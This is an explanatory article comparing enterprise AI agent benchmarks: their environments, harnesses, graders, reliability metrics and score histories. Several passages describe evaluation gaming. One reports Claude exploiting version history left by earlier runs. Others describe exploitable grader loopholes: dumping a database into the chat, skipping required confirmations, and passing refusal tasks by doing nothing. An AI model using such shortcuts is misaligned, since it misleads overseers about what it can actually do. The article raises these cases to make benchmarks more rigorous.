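# Enterprise agent benchmarks compared: WebArena, WorkArena, CRMArena, τ-bench and their successors

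## What an agent benchmark is and how its score is computed

An AI agent is a language model that acts in software over many steps to finish a task. An enterprise agent benchmark is a set of tasks that tests whether an agent can do office work in business software, such as refunding a customer, reassigning a support ticket or ordering a laptop. Researchers fill a working copy of the software with records, have the agent attempt the tasks, and check whether it completed them. The best-known enterprise agent benchmarks date from 2023 to 2025. WebArena and WorkArena test agents that work through a web browser, while CRMArena and τ-bench (tau-bench) test agents that call business functions directly.

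Older tests of language models compared text with an answer key. This is not enough to test an agent, because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" without issuing a refund. Testing an agent requires more components, and each one affects the score.

### The parts of a benchmark, in one refund

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its design with a fictional online shopper, Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows either one return or one exchange per delivered order. If she can do only one, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

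The task starts with the shop's database, which holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Mei's order lists the bottle at $54.04. The software and data together make up the environment. The instruction goes to a second language model, called a simulated user, which plays Mei, whereas many benchmarks give the whole instruction to the agent. Here the agent has to learn what Mei wants by talking to her. It also receives the shop's policy as a text document.

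The agent can act on the shop only through 15 functions, seven of which change records. One of those seven takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and files a return.

The harness is the program that shows the model the shop's software, passes on the model's actions and manages its memory. In Mei's case, the harness gives the model the policy and the list of functions, runs whichever function the model picks, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the harness together.

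A benchmark has to restore its data after each run. If the first run returned a bottle to a shop, for example, the second would find the return already under way, and an agent that did everything right would fail. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that runs several browser benchmarks through one interface. Each task has two procedures. One logs in, creates any records the task needs and states the goal, and the other checks after every action whether the agent has finished. WebArena's tasks share websites, so one task can spoil the data for another, and the toolkit has to run them in a fixed order with only two to four going at once. Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic's staff saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

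The last part is the grader, the program or model that decides whether a run passed. For Mei's task, it passes a run only if the final database matches a target in which the only change is the return of the bottle, and the agent's messages to Mei contain 54.04 and 41.64, the two amounts she could save.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) represents a task of this kind as x = (b₀, g, T, U, C), where b₀ is the starting data, g the user's goal, T the tools, U the simulated user and C the checks. The score also depends on the harness, which is not in the formula.

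### Four ways into the software

Mei's agent calls functions. An agent could process the same refund in three other ways, and benchmarks differ in which they allow.

An agent with a browser works through the same web pages as an employee. The harness gives the model each page as a screenshot or as a text outline of its buttons, links and fields, and the model replies with clicks, keystrokes and tab changes. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) numbers every element in its outlines, so the model can write "click [1582]" to press "Add to Cart". To handle a refund, the agent finds the order page, opens the return form, fills it in and submits it. This method works on any web software that people can use, but it takes many small steps.

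With function calls, the refund takes a single step. The software has an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that other programs can call, and the benchmark's designers give the model a list of these operations and their arguments.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard that lets software describe its operations, or "tools", to any model that connects. An MCP tool looks much like a function to the model. The practical difference is that a third party often writes the list of tools once for all users, so the agent can do only what that list includes.

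An agent with a terminal types commands and writes short programs that send requests to the software's API. It isn't given a list of operations, so it reads the documentation or tries a request and looks at the response.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes how three agents handled a request to order an iPad Pro. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed. The browser agent reached the right page but got lost in a form embedded in it and never completed the order. The terminal agent made formatting mistakes and sent requests to addresses that did not exist, then corrected itself and ordered the iPad for about a tenth of what the browser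 agent's attempt cost.

This is a single request chosen as an illustration, and the researchers deliberately used unmodified MCP tool lists. One more tool in the list might have reversed the first result. But access also affects scores beyond odd cases. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. The model scored 44.9% with a list of 60 functions and 69.4% with only a terminal.

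### Three ways to grade a run

When a task ends in an answer, the grader can compare its text with a key. Zhou and colleagues use three kinds of comparison: the answer must be identical to the key, it must contain the key, or a language model must judge that the two mean the same, so that "2h58min" and "2:58" both count. Checking whether the answer contains the key is simple but easy to fool. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent could pass a few τ-bench tasks by dumping the entire database into the chat, since that would include the right text.

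End-state grading scores a run only on the records it leaves behind, so neither the order of the agent's lookups nor a confident closing message affects the score. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models on their benchmark of 507 business tasks. In 85% of them, the agent had ended the conversation with a normal final message and no open question, and in 81% it had also changed at least one record. A grader that read only the messages, or checked only whether the agent had changed a record, would have passed most of these failures.

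End-state grading requires every task to have a known correct ending. Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions until only one final database was possible, running each retail task more than 40 times to look for ambiguity. Li and colleagues left out workflows with several defensible resolutions. This method therefore tends to exclude judgement calls, which are common in office work.

A language-model judge can grade things the other two cannot. Anthropic sketches a grader for an agent helping a frustrated customer with a refund. A program checks that the ticket is closed and that the refund went through for no more than $100. A second model then reads the conversation to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the actual policy. Model judges cost more, can give different verdicts on the same run, and must be compared regularly with human graders.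 Li and colleagues use one on only 30 of their 507 tasks, to keep the judge's variation out of the score. In the other 477 tasks, an agent that makes the correct refund but tells the customer the wrong amount can still pass.

A consistent grader matters most when researchers run the same task many times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives τ-bench's database comparison as a reason to use the benchmark for such tests, because the comparison involves no subjective judgment. If the grader's results also varied, researchers couldn't tell its inconsistency from the agent's.

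### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can process Mei's refund correctly in one run and botch it in the next. Three measures deal with this:

- pass@1 is the success rate on one run, averaged over tasks.
- pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of k runs.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k runs. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work like customer service, where the same request arrives again and again.

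Suppose agent A solves every task with probability 0.6, while agent B always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. On any task, agent A has a 1.7% chance (0.6⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row and a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.4⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Agent B meets either standard on 60% of tasks.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: 0.6 on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
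| Agent B: always the same 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A company could use agent B by finding out which kinds of request it handles and sending the others to staff. That would not work with agent A, which can fail on any kind of request, even though its pass@1 is identical and its pass@8 is far better.

These two agents have the lowest and highest pass^k possible for their pass@1. Pass^k averages each task's success probability raised to the power k, so for a given pass@1 it is lowest when every task has the same probability and highest when the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. An agent with a pass@1 of 60% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 1.7% to 60%.

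Real models vary across that range. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times per model. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had nearly equal pass@1 scores of 58.3% and 57.4%, but their pass^20 scores were 46.9% and 17.6%. Astra resembles agent B in that it solved 231 tasks in all 20 runs and 147 in none. Kimi-K3 solved 68 tasks in every run and failed only 31 in every run, so its pass@20 was higher, at 93.9% against Astra's 71.0%.

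Papers estimate pass^k in two ways, so comparing their results needs some care. If an agent passes c of n runs on a task, Yao and colleagues compute the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run passed, C(c, k) / C(n, k). This estimate is unbiased, but it is zero for any task with fewer than k passes. Li and colleagues instead raise the observed pass rate to the power k, (c/n)^k, which gives some credit for near misses. Kimi-K3 passed every run on 68 of 507 tasks, so its pass^20 would be 13.4% by the first method, rather than the 17.6% given by the second.

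Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect the same result every time. Refunds belong in the second group both because users expect consistency and because a failed first attempt may already have refunded the wrong item. A shop cannot restore its database between attempts as the benchmark does.

### When a score overstates or understates

A benchmark score overstates an agent's competence if it is higher than the agent's success rate on the real job the benchmark represents, and understates it if it is lower. Measuring success on the real job is expensive, so people who argue that a benchmark's scores are too high or too low usually do so by identifying a cause. There are three main causes.

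Li and colleagues' simulated users stay cooperative, stick to one goal and never misremember an order number. Real customers can be uncooperative, change their minds and get details wrong, so an agent's score with simulated users probably overstates how well it would do the job.

A benchmark may be harder than the job it represents. The agent that could not order an iPad lacked a tool that any company seriously using it for orders would have supplied, so a score from that setup understates how well the agent would perform at work.

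The grader may also make mistakes, which can raise or lower a score. Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks are requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The correct final database for these tasks is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them all. Grading errors can also lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then noticed, among other faults, that the grader rejected 96.12 where the key had 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so not all of the gain came from fixing the grader.

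### Four questions for comparing benchmarks

Much of the difference between a benchmark and the job comes down to four things, and Mei's refund has an answer for each.

A benchmark's domains are the fields of work it covers, such as retail support or finance. Mei's domain is retail, and an agent's skill there may not carry over to other domains. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of runs on Li and colleagues' retail tasks but 8.3% on their car-insurance tasks.

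Tasks differ in how many applications they involve. An application is one program with its own data store, such as a mailbox or a customer database. A platform, such as ServiceNow or Salesforce, is one vendor's system with many modules that share data, so working across its modules differs from working across applications. Mei's agent uses a single shop database, but in a real company the order, the payment and the emails about them may well be in three separate applications.

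Mei's shop is a static database, meaning it starts the same in every run and changes only when the agent (or, in some benchmarks, a simulated user) changes it. A dynamic database also changes for reasons outside the agent's control while it works, such as a colleague cancelling the order in the middle of the conversation. The agent may also make a change that nobody requested, which is called a side effect. τ-bench catches side effects by comparing the whole database with the target.

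τ-bench enforces some company rules in software. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not on the customer's profile, the function returns an error. Other rules appear only in the policy text, and the agent has to remember them. For example, the policy requires Mei's confirmation before the agent files the return. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip this step and still pass, because the final database would look the same.

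## WebArena and WorkArena: agents that work through a browser

WebArena and WorkArena give the agent working web software, whereas the shop in τ-bench consists of a database and 15 functions, with no web pages. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built WebArena in 2023 from copies of everyday kinds of website. WorkArena, by Drouin, Gasse and colleagues (2024), runs on ServiceNow. Neither benchmark has a simulated user.

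### Copies instead of live websites

Tests on live websites are hard to repeat. Many sites block automated visitors with CAPTCHAs, and their owners change the content and layout, so two agents tested three months apart would face different tasks. Some earlier benchmarks used pages saved in advance, which limited agents to those pages. Others used simplified sites.

Zhou and colleagues ran complete websites on their own machines, so the agent can click on anything and change records. Each site runs in its own Docker container, started from a package that holds the program, its database and everything else it needs. To reset a site, the researchers delete the container and start a new one from the original package, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Other groups can download the packages and test their agents on identical sites, as long as the downloads still work. *Web$hell* (2026)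 could run only 789 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia copy could not be downloaded.

To decide which sites to copy, the researchers went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and noted what they had been trying to do each time. Four kinds of site stood out, and they built one of each from open-source software:

- an online shop with about 90,000 products
- a forum with 127,390 posts from Reddit
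- GitLab, where software teams store code and review changes to it, with 300 projects
- the management system of an online store, where staff edit products and look up orders and customers.

WebArena also includes a map of the northeastern United States, an offline copy of English Wikipedia, a calculator and a notepad. The agent starts out logged in as a user with an existing account history. In the shop, it is a customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and in the management system, it is the store's owner, who can read and change everything.

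The browsing of a dozen computer scientists is a narrow sample of office work, which probably explains why WebArena has a site for software development but none for payroll, accounting or IT support.

### From 241 templates to 812 tasks

The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, with some ideas from ChatGPT, and encouraged each other to add unusual constraints. Each task had to take more than one or two actions and work as a template. For example, "Create a Reddit account identical to my GitLab one" became a sentence with two blanks for site names, which could be filled differently to make more tasks. They made 812 tasks from 241 templates, an average of 3.3 per template.

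Tasks from the same template can differ a good deal in difficulty. For example, "Fork metaseq" requires the agent to copy one GitLab project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires it to find and copy every project Facebook has there.

Of WebArena's 812 tasks, 325 call for an answer, 76 for reaching a particular page and 411 for a change to a site's content or settings. Only 48 need more than one site. In one of these, the agent looks up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, finds them on the map, works out a short route between them and writes the route into a file on GitLab.

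### How WebArena decides whether a run passed

For tasks that end in an answer, WebArena uses the three text comparisons described earlier. One task is to name the customer with the most cancelled orders. It uses *exact match*, so the agent has to reply "Samantha Jones" and nothing else. Another is to find a customer's name and email address from a phone number. It uses *must include*, so any reply containing both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" passes.

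The third comparison, *fuzzy match*, uses GPT-4 as the judge. One task is to compare the walking and driving times from a cinema to a museum, and the answer key lists "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". A reply that swaps the two times should fail, even though it contains both. Zhou and colleagues checked 40 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. Most of the judging is easy, since 49 of the 82 tasks that need it have a date or a length of time as the answer.

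When a task requires the agent to reach a page or change something on the site, a program inspects the website. For "Checkout merge requests assigned to me" (proposed code changes waiting for the user's review), it compares the address of the page where the agent stopped with the correct address. When the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program finds the user's latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". For other tasks, the program finds the content with a database query or a call to the site's API.

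As in τ-bench, the agent can reach the goal by any route, but the program checks only for the content it was written to find. A post saying that nobody needs a car in NYC would pass, and so would a correct post made after three unwanted ones.

Some tasks are impossible. One is to give the shop's contact number, which appears nowhere on the site, so the correct response is "N/A". The published pass rates imply that there are 36 such tasks.

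### WebArena scores from 2023 to 2026

The best agent in the original WebArena paper used GPT-4 and passed 14.41% of the tasks. When the prompt also told the agent to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible and scored 11.70%, but it correctly identified 28 of the 36 impossible tasks instead of 16.

For comparison, five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They passed 78.24% of the tasks and took 110 seconds per task on average. Half of their failures came from misreading the question, such as giving a distance instead of a time, or from leaving something out. An employee who knew the software would probably have done better, so 78% is a modest standard for office work.

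Agents have since caught up with the students. The table shows results on the whole benchmark. The middle three appear on Steel.dev's public leaderboard.

| Date | Agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 agent in the original paper | 14.4% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o agent built by Drouin and colleagues | 23.5% |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 58.1% |
| January 2026 | OpAgent | 71.6% |
| February 2026 | WebTactix | 74.3% |
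| May 2026 | cotomi Act | 75.7% |

WebTactix's score leaves out 13 tasks. Its 594 passes would be 73.2% of all 812.

cotomi Act is the work of Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) at NEC, who describe it in *cotomi Act*. They found that WebArena's automatic grader gives wrong verdicts on a noticeable share of tasks, so three people checked every verdict by hand. On the 179 tasks for which recordings of human attempts exist, the agent passed 80.4%, against the students' 78.2%. That difference amounts to about four tasks, so it is safer to call the two level. The agent also had help from its harness. At each step the model proposed several actions, and the harness chose among them before doing anything. Without this and a procedure for splitting up long tasks, the agent passed 76.5% of the 179.

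Better harnesses seem to have contributed about as much as better models to the rise in scores since 2023. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) compared models in one fairly plain harness on 381 of the tasks, where GPT-4o scored 31.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 51.2%. OpAgent also uses Gemini 3 Pro, but adds separate planning and checking roles and a second model trained to locate items on the page, and it reached 71.6% on the full set. The comparison is loose because the task sets differ.

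OpAgent, Operator and several other high scorers also had hints in their prompts about how particular WebArena sites work. WebArena has no hidden test set, so developers can adapt an agent to the tasks used to measure it, and a company choosing an agent for other websites could be misled. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) raised this problem early, when an agent called SteP led with 35.8%. A company could fairly write such hints for its own software, and the score would then be a better guide to what the agent can do there. cotomi Act's prompts only clarify the format of answers, but its developers chose parts of the harness by comparing 39 designs on 82 tasks from a corrected edition of WebArena, so the problem still applies to some extent.

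That corrected edition is WebArena-Verified. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), people audited the tasks and answer keys, and fixed rules replaced the model judge. Neurohive's *ClawBench*, a news article about another benchmark, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.4% on WebArena-Verified. Scores from the two editions are not directly comparable. Some teams also change how the original is graded. For *Surfer 2* (2025), five GPT-4.1 judges voted on each answer.

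### WorkArena: single operations on ServiceNow

Drouin and colleagues thought public websites were a poor stand-in for workplace software, which is often built for function more than ease of use. Most of them work at ServiceNow, and they built WorkArena on the company's own platform, which more than 7,000 companies used by 2023 for IT support, human resources, customer service and security. The tasks run on Personal Developer Instances, which are real cloud copies of ServiceNow that the company gives developers for free.

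WorkArena starts from the example of an IT worker who sets up accounts for new employees. She reads a dashboard that summarises her work, opens the list of requests through a menu, filters it to find her own and sorts them by priority. Then she fills in a form for each new user and orders a laptop from a catalogue. WorkArena tests each of these operations separately, using 33 templates that produce 19,912 instances when their blanks are filled in.

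| Operation | Templates | Instances | What the grader reads | GPT-4o in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter or sort a list | 12 | 6,900 | the list on the page | 5.0% |
| Create a record with a form | 5 | 5,000 | the new database record | 40.0% |
| Order from the catalogue | 9 | 3,550 | the order in the database | 77.8% |
| Read a chart on a dashboard | 4 | 1,862 | the agent's answer | 62.5% |
| Use a menu or log in as someone else | 2 | 1,600 | the page or user reached | 60.0% |
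| Find a fact in the knowledge base | 1 | 1,000 | the agent's answer | 80.0% |
| All | 33 | 19,912 | | 42.7% |

WorkArena has about 600 instances per template, compared with WebArena's 3.3, but the extra instances vary the values in an operation and add no new kinds of work.

The instruction always contains every value the agent needs. If the task is to report an IT fault, the instruction lists what to put in each field of the form. The agent has to open the form, find and fill in the fields, some of which are behind tabs, and submit the form. The grader then queries ServiceNow's database for the record the agent created and compares its values with those in the instruction. For a laptop order, it looks up the order and checks the item, the quantity and the chosen options.

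Filtering a list doesn't create a database record, so a program running in the browser checks the list itself. For knowledge base tasks, the grader accepts several versions of the answer, such as "85%" for a satisfaction level of "8.5/10". WorkArena checks only 14 of its 33 templates against the database, so, like WebArena, it mixes record checks with answer checks.

Each template also comes with a script that solves the task by operating the browser, which proves that the task is possible. ServiceNow's product updates can break tasks, a problem that WebArena's frozen copies don't have. If a script stops working, the maintainers know which task to repair.

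GPT-4o scored 5% on list tasks because the interface was hard to operate, not because the reasoning was hard. The agent had to open a hidden menu, add up to five conditions and fill in each one, using page elements that do not follow web standards. ServiceNow's pages also contain 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, so the agent worked from a shorter outline, which the harness cut off at 40,000 tokens. The harness also stopped every run after 15 steps, which accounts for part of the low score. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks take more steps than that for an agent that, like theirs, performs one action at a time.

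By April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro passed 79.7% of 330 runs in Lù and Reddy's test. Some of the remaining failures come from unfamiliarity with the platform. When Oyamada and colleagues gave their agent written procedures taken from earlier successful catalogue orders, its success rate on such orders rose from about 75% to about 99%. The procedures came from the same templates as the test, so this is close to a best case, but a company whose staff regularly place the same orders could arrange something similar.

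### WorkArena++: operations joined into workflows

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) combines single operations into longer workflows. Most of the operations come from WorkArena, but a few are new, such as editing an existing record. To set up a new employee, for example, the agent goes to the user list, creates the account, opens the catalogue, orders a laptop and assigns it to that person. A chain of smaller solution scripts solves each workflow, and a chain of smaller checks grades it.

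WorkArena++ has 341 workflows, each in two versions, for a total of 682 tasks. In the version called L2 (level 2; the original WorkArena is L1), the agent gets the steps in a chat message. For an expense task, it has to open the list of expense lines, filter it for a certain code and delete the duplicates, keeping one of each. In L3, the message just says to complete the task, and a ticket on the screen refers the agent to a knowledge base article with the rules for handling duplicate expenses. L3 is closer to how office workers receive assignments, and the agent has to remember the ticket while it looks for the article.

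Of the 341 workflows, 156 require decisions based on data, such as choosing the investments with the highest return within a budget. Another 66 involve planning, such as moving work from busy employees to less busy ones. In 52 the request is impossible, and in some of these the agent also has to explain why, for example by naming the form field that does not exist. The other 67 test whether the agent can look up information or carry details from page to page.

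People find these tasks easy. Fifteen volunteers, most with little or no experience of ServiceNow, passed 93.9% of 98 task instances after watching a 15-minute video and exploring the platform for another 15 minutes. On the same instances, GPT-4o passed 2.1% of the L2 tasks and none of the L3 tasks. It sometimes tried to click buttons that did not exist, including one that would have created exactly the filter it needed. On L3 tasks, it sometimes started by trying to edit locked parts of the ticket.

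Later models did much better on L2. In December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues reported 39.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.5% for GPT-4o. In April 2026, Lù and Reddy reported 41.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The small gap between 39.1% and 41.6% is weak evidence that progress stalled, because Lù and Reddy used 185 L2 tasks instead of the standard 235, and the harnesses may differ. Google has also replaced Gemini 3 Pro since then, so the best current models probably score higher. Lù and Reddy did not test L3, the version most like real work.

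### Several unrelated sites against one company platform

Lù and Reddy's main experiment tests how far training on WebArena's sites carries over to ServiceNow. They trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 2,322 successful runs on those sites, using tasks that were not in the benchmark. Its WebArena score rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. Its WorkArena score rose from 33.3% to 51.5%, although the training included nothing from ServiceNow. On L2, however, its score rose only from 2.2% to 9.7%. Filling in forms and reading tables seem to be general skills, while carrying out a long workflow seems to require skills that this training mostly did not teach.

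The benchmarks also differ in how faithfully they represent a workplace. WebArena has more variety, since an agent must handle a shop, a forum, a code host and a map, all designed differently. But these sites are not connected. The shop and the store's management system run on the same e-commerce software, yet each has its own container and data, so an order placed in the shop never appears in the management system. WebArena also leaves out support tickets, approvals, company policies and colleagues. A 2026 successor, *WebArena-Pro*, extends the range to 20 applications.

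WorkArena runs on ServiceNow itself, with its awkward forms and linked tables. A user account created in one part of the platform is there when the agent assigns a laptop in another. This makes WorkArena a better test than WebArena for companies that use ServiceNow, but a weaker guide for others. It is also harder to control. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that researchers can restore WebArena's containers to an exact earlier state, but not a remote ServiceNow instance. WorkArena++ reduces this problem by creating a new user account for every task and deleting it afterwards.

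The more serious gap in WorkArena and WorkArena++ is that all the work takes place inside ServiceNow, as Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge. A new employee usually also needs a mailbox, a payroll entry and a badge, which many companies handle in other systems.

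## CRMArena and τ-bench: agents that call business functions

CRMArena also runs entirely on one vendor's platform, Salesforce, but its agents send queries and call functions instead of clicking through pages. Companies use Salesforce for customer relationship management (CRM), storing customers' details, orders, complaints and messages where any employee can look them up. τ-bench uses small databases built for the benchmark instead of a vendor's platform, and its difficulty comes from following written rules and talking with a customer.

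### CRMArena: an invented shoe company

Companies do not publish their customer records, so *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) uses a fictional shoe company with four years of history. The researchers work at Salesforce and copied the layout of its customer-service product. The shoe company's data is stored in 16 tables, which Salesforce calls objects, for records such as accounts, orders, support cases, emails and help articles. Each object refers to 1.31 others on average. By the researchers' count, τ-bench has three objects, with an average of 0.67 references each.

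GPT-4o generated the records ten at a time. Random records would contain no patterns to find, so the researchers gave customers and employees hidden traits. A customer's shopping habits determine what they buy and when, and an employee's skills determine whether they solve a case or pass it to a colleague. The researchers used these traits to work out the correct answers, but left the traits out of the copy they uploaded to Salesforce because a real company would not have that information.

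They also filtered the data for one task, in which the agent has to work out which product a customer means from a loose description. They showed GPT-4o each description with a list of the customer's purchases and dropped the descriptions it matched to the wrong product. This removes unfair questions, but probably some hard ones too. Ten people who use Salesforce every day then tried five questions each, and nine rated the result as realistic or very realistic.

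CRMArena has nine task types, drawn from three jobs in a customer-service department. Each type has 130 questions, 1,170 in total. The questions about help articles come from the articles. The rest come from 14 handwritten templates, which a language model reworded. The table shows the scores of OpenAI's o1, the best model in the paper.

| Job | Task | o1 writing its own queries | o1 with ready-made functions |
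|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Choose the best employee for a new case | 70.0% | 60.8% |
| Manager | Find who closes cases fastest or slowest | 51.5% | 68.5% |
| Manager | Find who passes on the most or fewest cases | 54.6% | 66.9% |
| Service employee | Identify the product a customer means | 34.6% | 60.0% |
| Service employee | Find the policy that a colleague broke | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| Service employee | Answer a question from the help articles | 58.8% | 39.2% |
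| Analyst | Find a product's most common problem | 81.5% | 99.2% |
| Analyst | Find the month with the most cases | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Analyst | Find the region that closes cases fastest | 63.1% | 74.8% |
| All | | 57.7% | 64.3% |

Most answers are record IDs and must match the answer key exactly. For help-article questions, the grader measures how many words the answer shares with the key.

The agent either writes its own queries in Salesforce's two query languages, one for exact conditions and one for searching text, or chooses from 27 functions that the researchers wrote on top of those languages, some of which also do the arithmetic. Using the functions raised GPT-4o's score from 38.2% to 54.4% but lowered the smaller GPT-4o mini's from 28.3% to 19.5%. The model then doesn't have to work out how the tables connect, but it still has to choose the right functions and pass results from one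 to the next.

The correct answer is "None" for 30% of the questions about broken policies, so an agent that always replied "None" would score 30%. That equals o1's score with queries and is higher than its score with functions.

### CRMArena-Pro: sales, two kinds of customer and conversations

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) extended the benchmark to 19 task types. The new tasks cover sales and "configure, price, quote", in which a salesperson works out which products fit together, what they cost and what to offer. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a quote breaks the company's pricing rules.

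The benchmark now uses two invented companies, each with 25 objects. The one that sells to other businesses has 29,101 records, and the one that sells to consumers has 54,569. Salesforce users found them less convincing than the shoe company: 66.7% of ratings for the business data and 62.3% for the consumer data were "realistic" or better. Each task type has 100 questions per company, for a total of 3,800. Another 480 questions test whether the agent refuses to reveal confidential information.

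The researchers sort the task types into four skills. In the single-turn version, the agent gets the whole question at once. In the multi-turn version, it has to draw the details out of a simulated user. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall single-turn scores of the nine models:

| Skill | Task types | Business, single-turn | Consumer, single-turn | Business, multi-turn | Consumer, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
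| Workflow execution | 2 | 83.0% | 90.0% | 54.5% | 40.0% |
| Policy compliance | 4 | 41.0% | 42.0% | 27.0% | 25.8% |
| Finding and interpreting text | 5 | 34.7% | 36.2% | 20.7% | 19.8% |
| Querying and calculating | 8 | 57.6% | 64.9% | 38.3% | 35.9% |
| Overall | 19 | 54.1% | 58.3% | 35.1% | 30.0% |

The paper's main result is a fall from about 58% to about 35%, but those two figures come from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 54.1% to 35.1% on data from the company that sells to businesses, and from 58.3% to 30.0% on data from the one that sells to consumers. The overall scores give each skill equal weight, so the two workflow task types count as much as the eight querying types. If every task type counted equally, the single-turn scores would be 50.8% and 55.2%.

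Workflow execution is the easiest skill, probably because the question includes the procedure. In one example, a customer cannot open the training modules for a product, and the agent has to choose an employee for the case. Under the rule given in the question, the case goes to whoever has closed the most cases about the most similar issue. Ties are broken first by the most closed cases about that product, then by the fewest open cases. The agent has to run the right searches, count the cases and reply with the employee's ID.

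In the multi-turn version, the simulated user reveals the rule only gradually. For example, if the question is which employee closed cases fastest in the second quarter of 2025, the simulated user starts by asking who performed best, and the agent has to ask what "best" means. Huang and colleagues read 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations, and in nine of them the agent never collected all the information it needed. Models that asked more questions tended to score higher.

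Part of this drop is probably an artifact of the setup. An employee who wants a case assigned would expect the agent to know the company's rule, and a company using such an agent would put the rule in its instructions. An agent with the rules in its prompt would therefore score higher than it does in the multi-turn setting, although vague requests are common at work.

### CRMArena's agents never change a record

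Despite its name, "workflow execution" only requires the agent to name the employee who should get a case, not to assign it. In all 19 task types of CRMArena-Pro, the agent can only search records and reply, because Salesforce's two query languages only read data. The grader checks the reply, which is an ID, a label or a short text. In a task about sales deals filed under the wrong stage, the question includes the instruction "You don't need to actually update the stage".

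The original CRMArena has the same limit because its 27 functions also use those query languages. *CRMWeaver* (2025), a paper on training agents for both benchmarks, lists only three actions: running a query, calculating a date and submitting an answer.

The 83% on workflow execution therefore measures how often the agent makes the right decision. To carry out that decision, the agent would still have to find the right record, change the right field and leave everything else alone. Other Salesforce researchers have since built a benchmark in which agents do change records. It has 555 tasks in nine business domains (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026, *CRM-Agent-Bench*).

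### τ-bench: one conversation from start to finish

In τ-bench, by contrast, the agent's goal is usually to change the right record. The benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for other businesses. At each turn, the agent either calls a database function or sends a message to a simulated customer, which replies. Only the agent sees the results of function calls. The policy of the business it serves stays in its prompt throughout.

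A model plays the customer, following a script that the agent cannot see. The script gives the customer's name, what they want, what they would settle for and how they talk. The model sees only the script and the messages, not the database or the policy. It is instructed to reveal information a little at a time and not to invent details missing from the script. It words its messages differently in each run, so eight runs of a task produce eight different conversations about the same request.

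For example, this is how a successful run goes with Mei Davis, the shopper who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions:

1. The simulated Mei asks for the return and the exchange together.
2. The policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity by email address, or by name and postcode, so the agent asks for these. It uses her answer to look up her account and then the order.
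3. The agent looks up every version of the pet bed and the chair, picks the cheapest in stock and works out that the exchange would save $41.64. Returning the bottle would bring back $54.04.
4. The agent explains that the policy allows only one of the two. Mei asks how much each would save and chooses the return, which saves more.
5. The agent lists the details of the return, Mei says yes, and the agent files it.
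6. The simulated Mei sends a marker that ends the conversation.

The grader then runs the correct actions on a fresh copy of the shop's database to get the result it compares against. An agent that filed the exchange would fail the task even if it then noticed its mistake, because the policy allows only one request per order.

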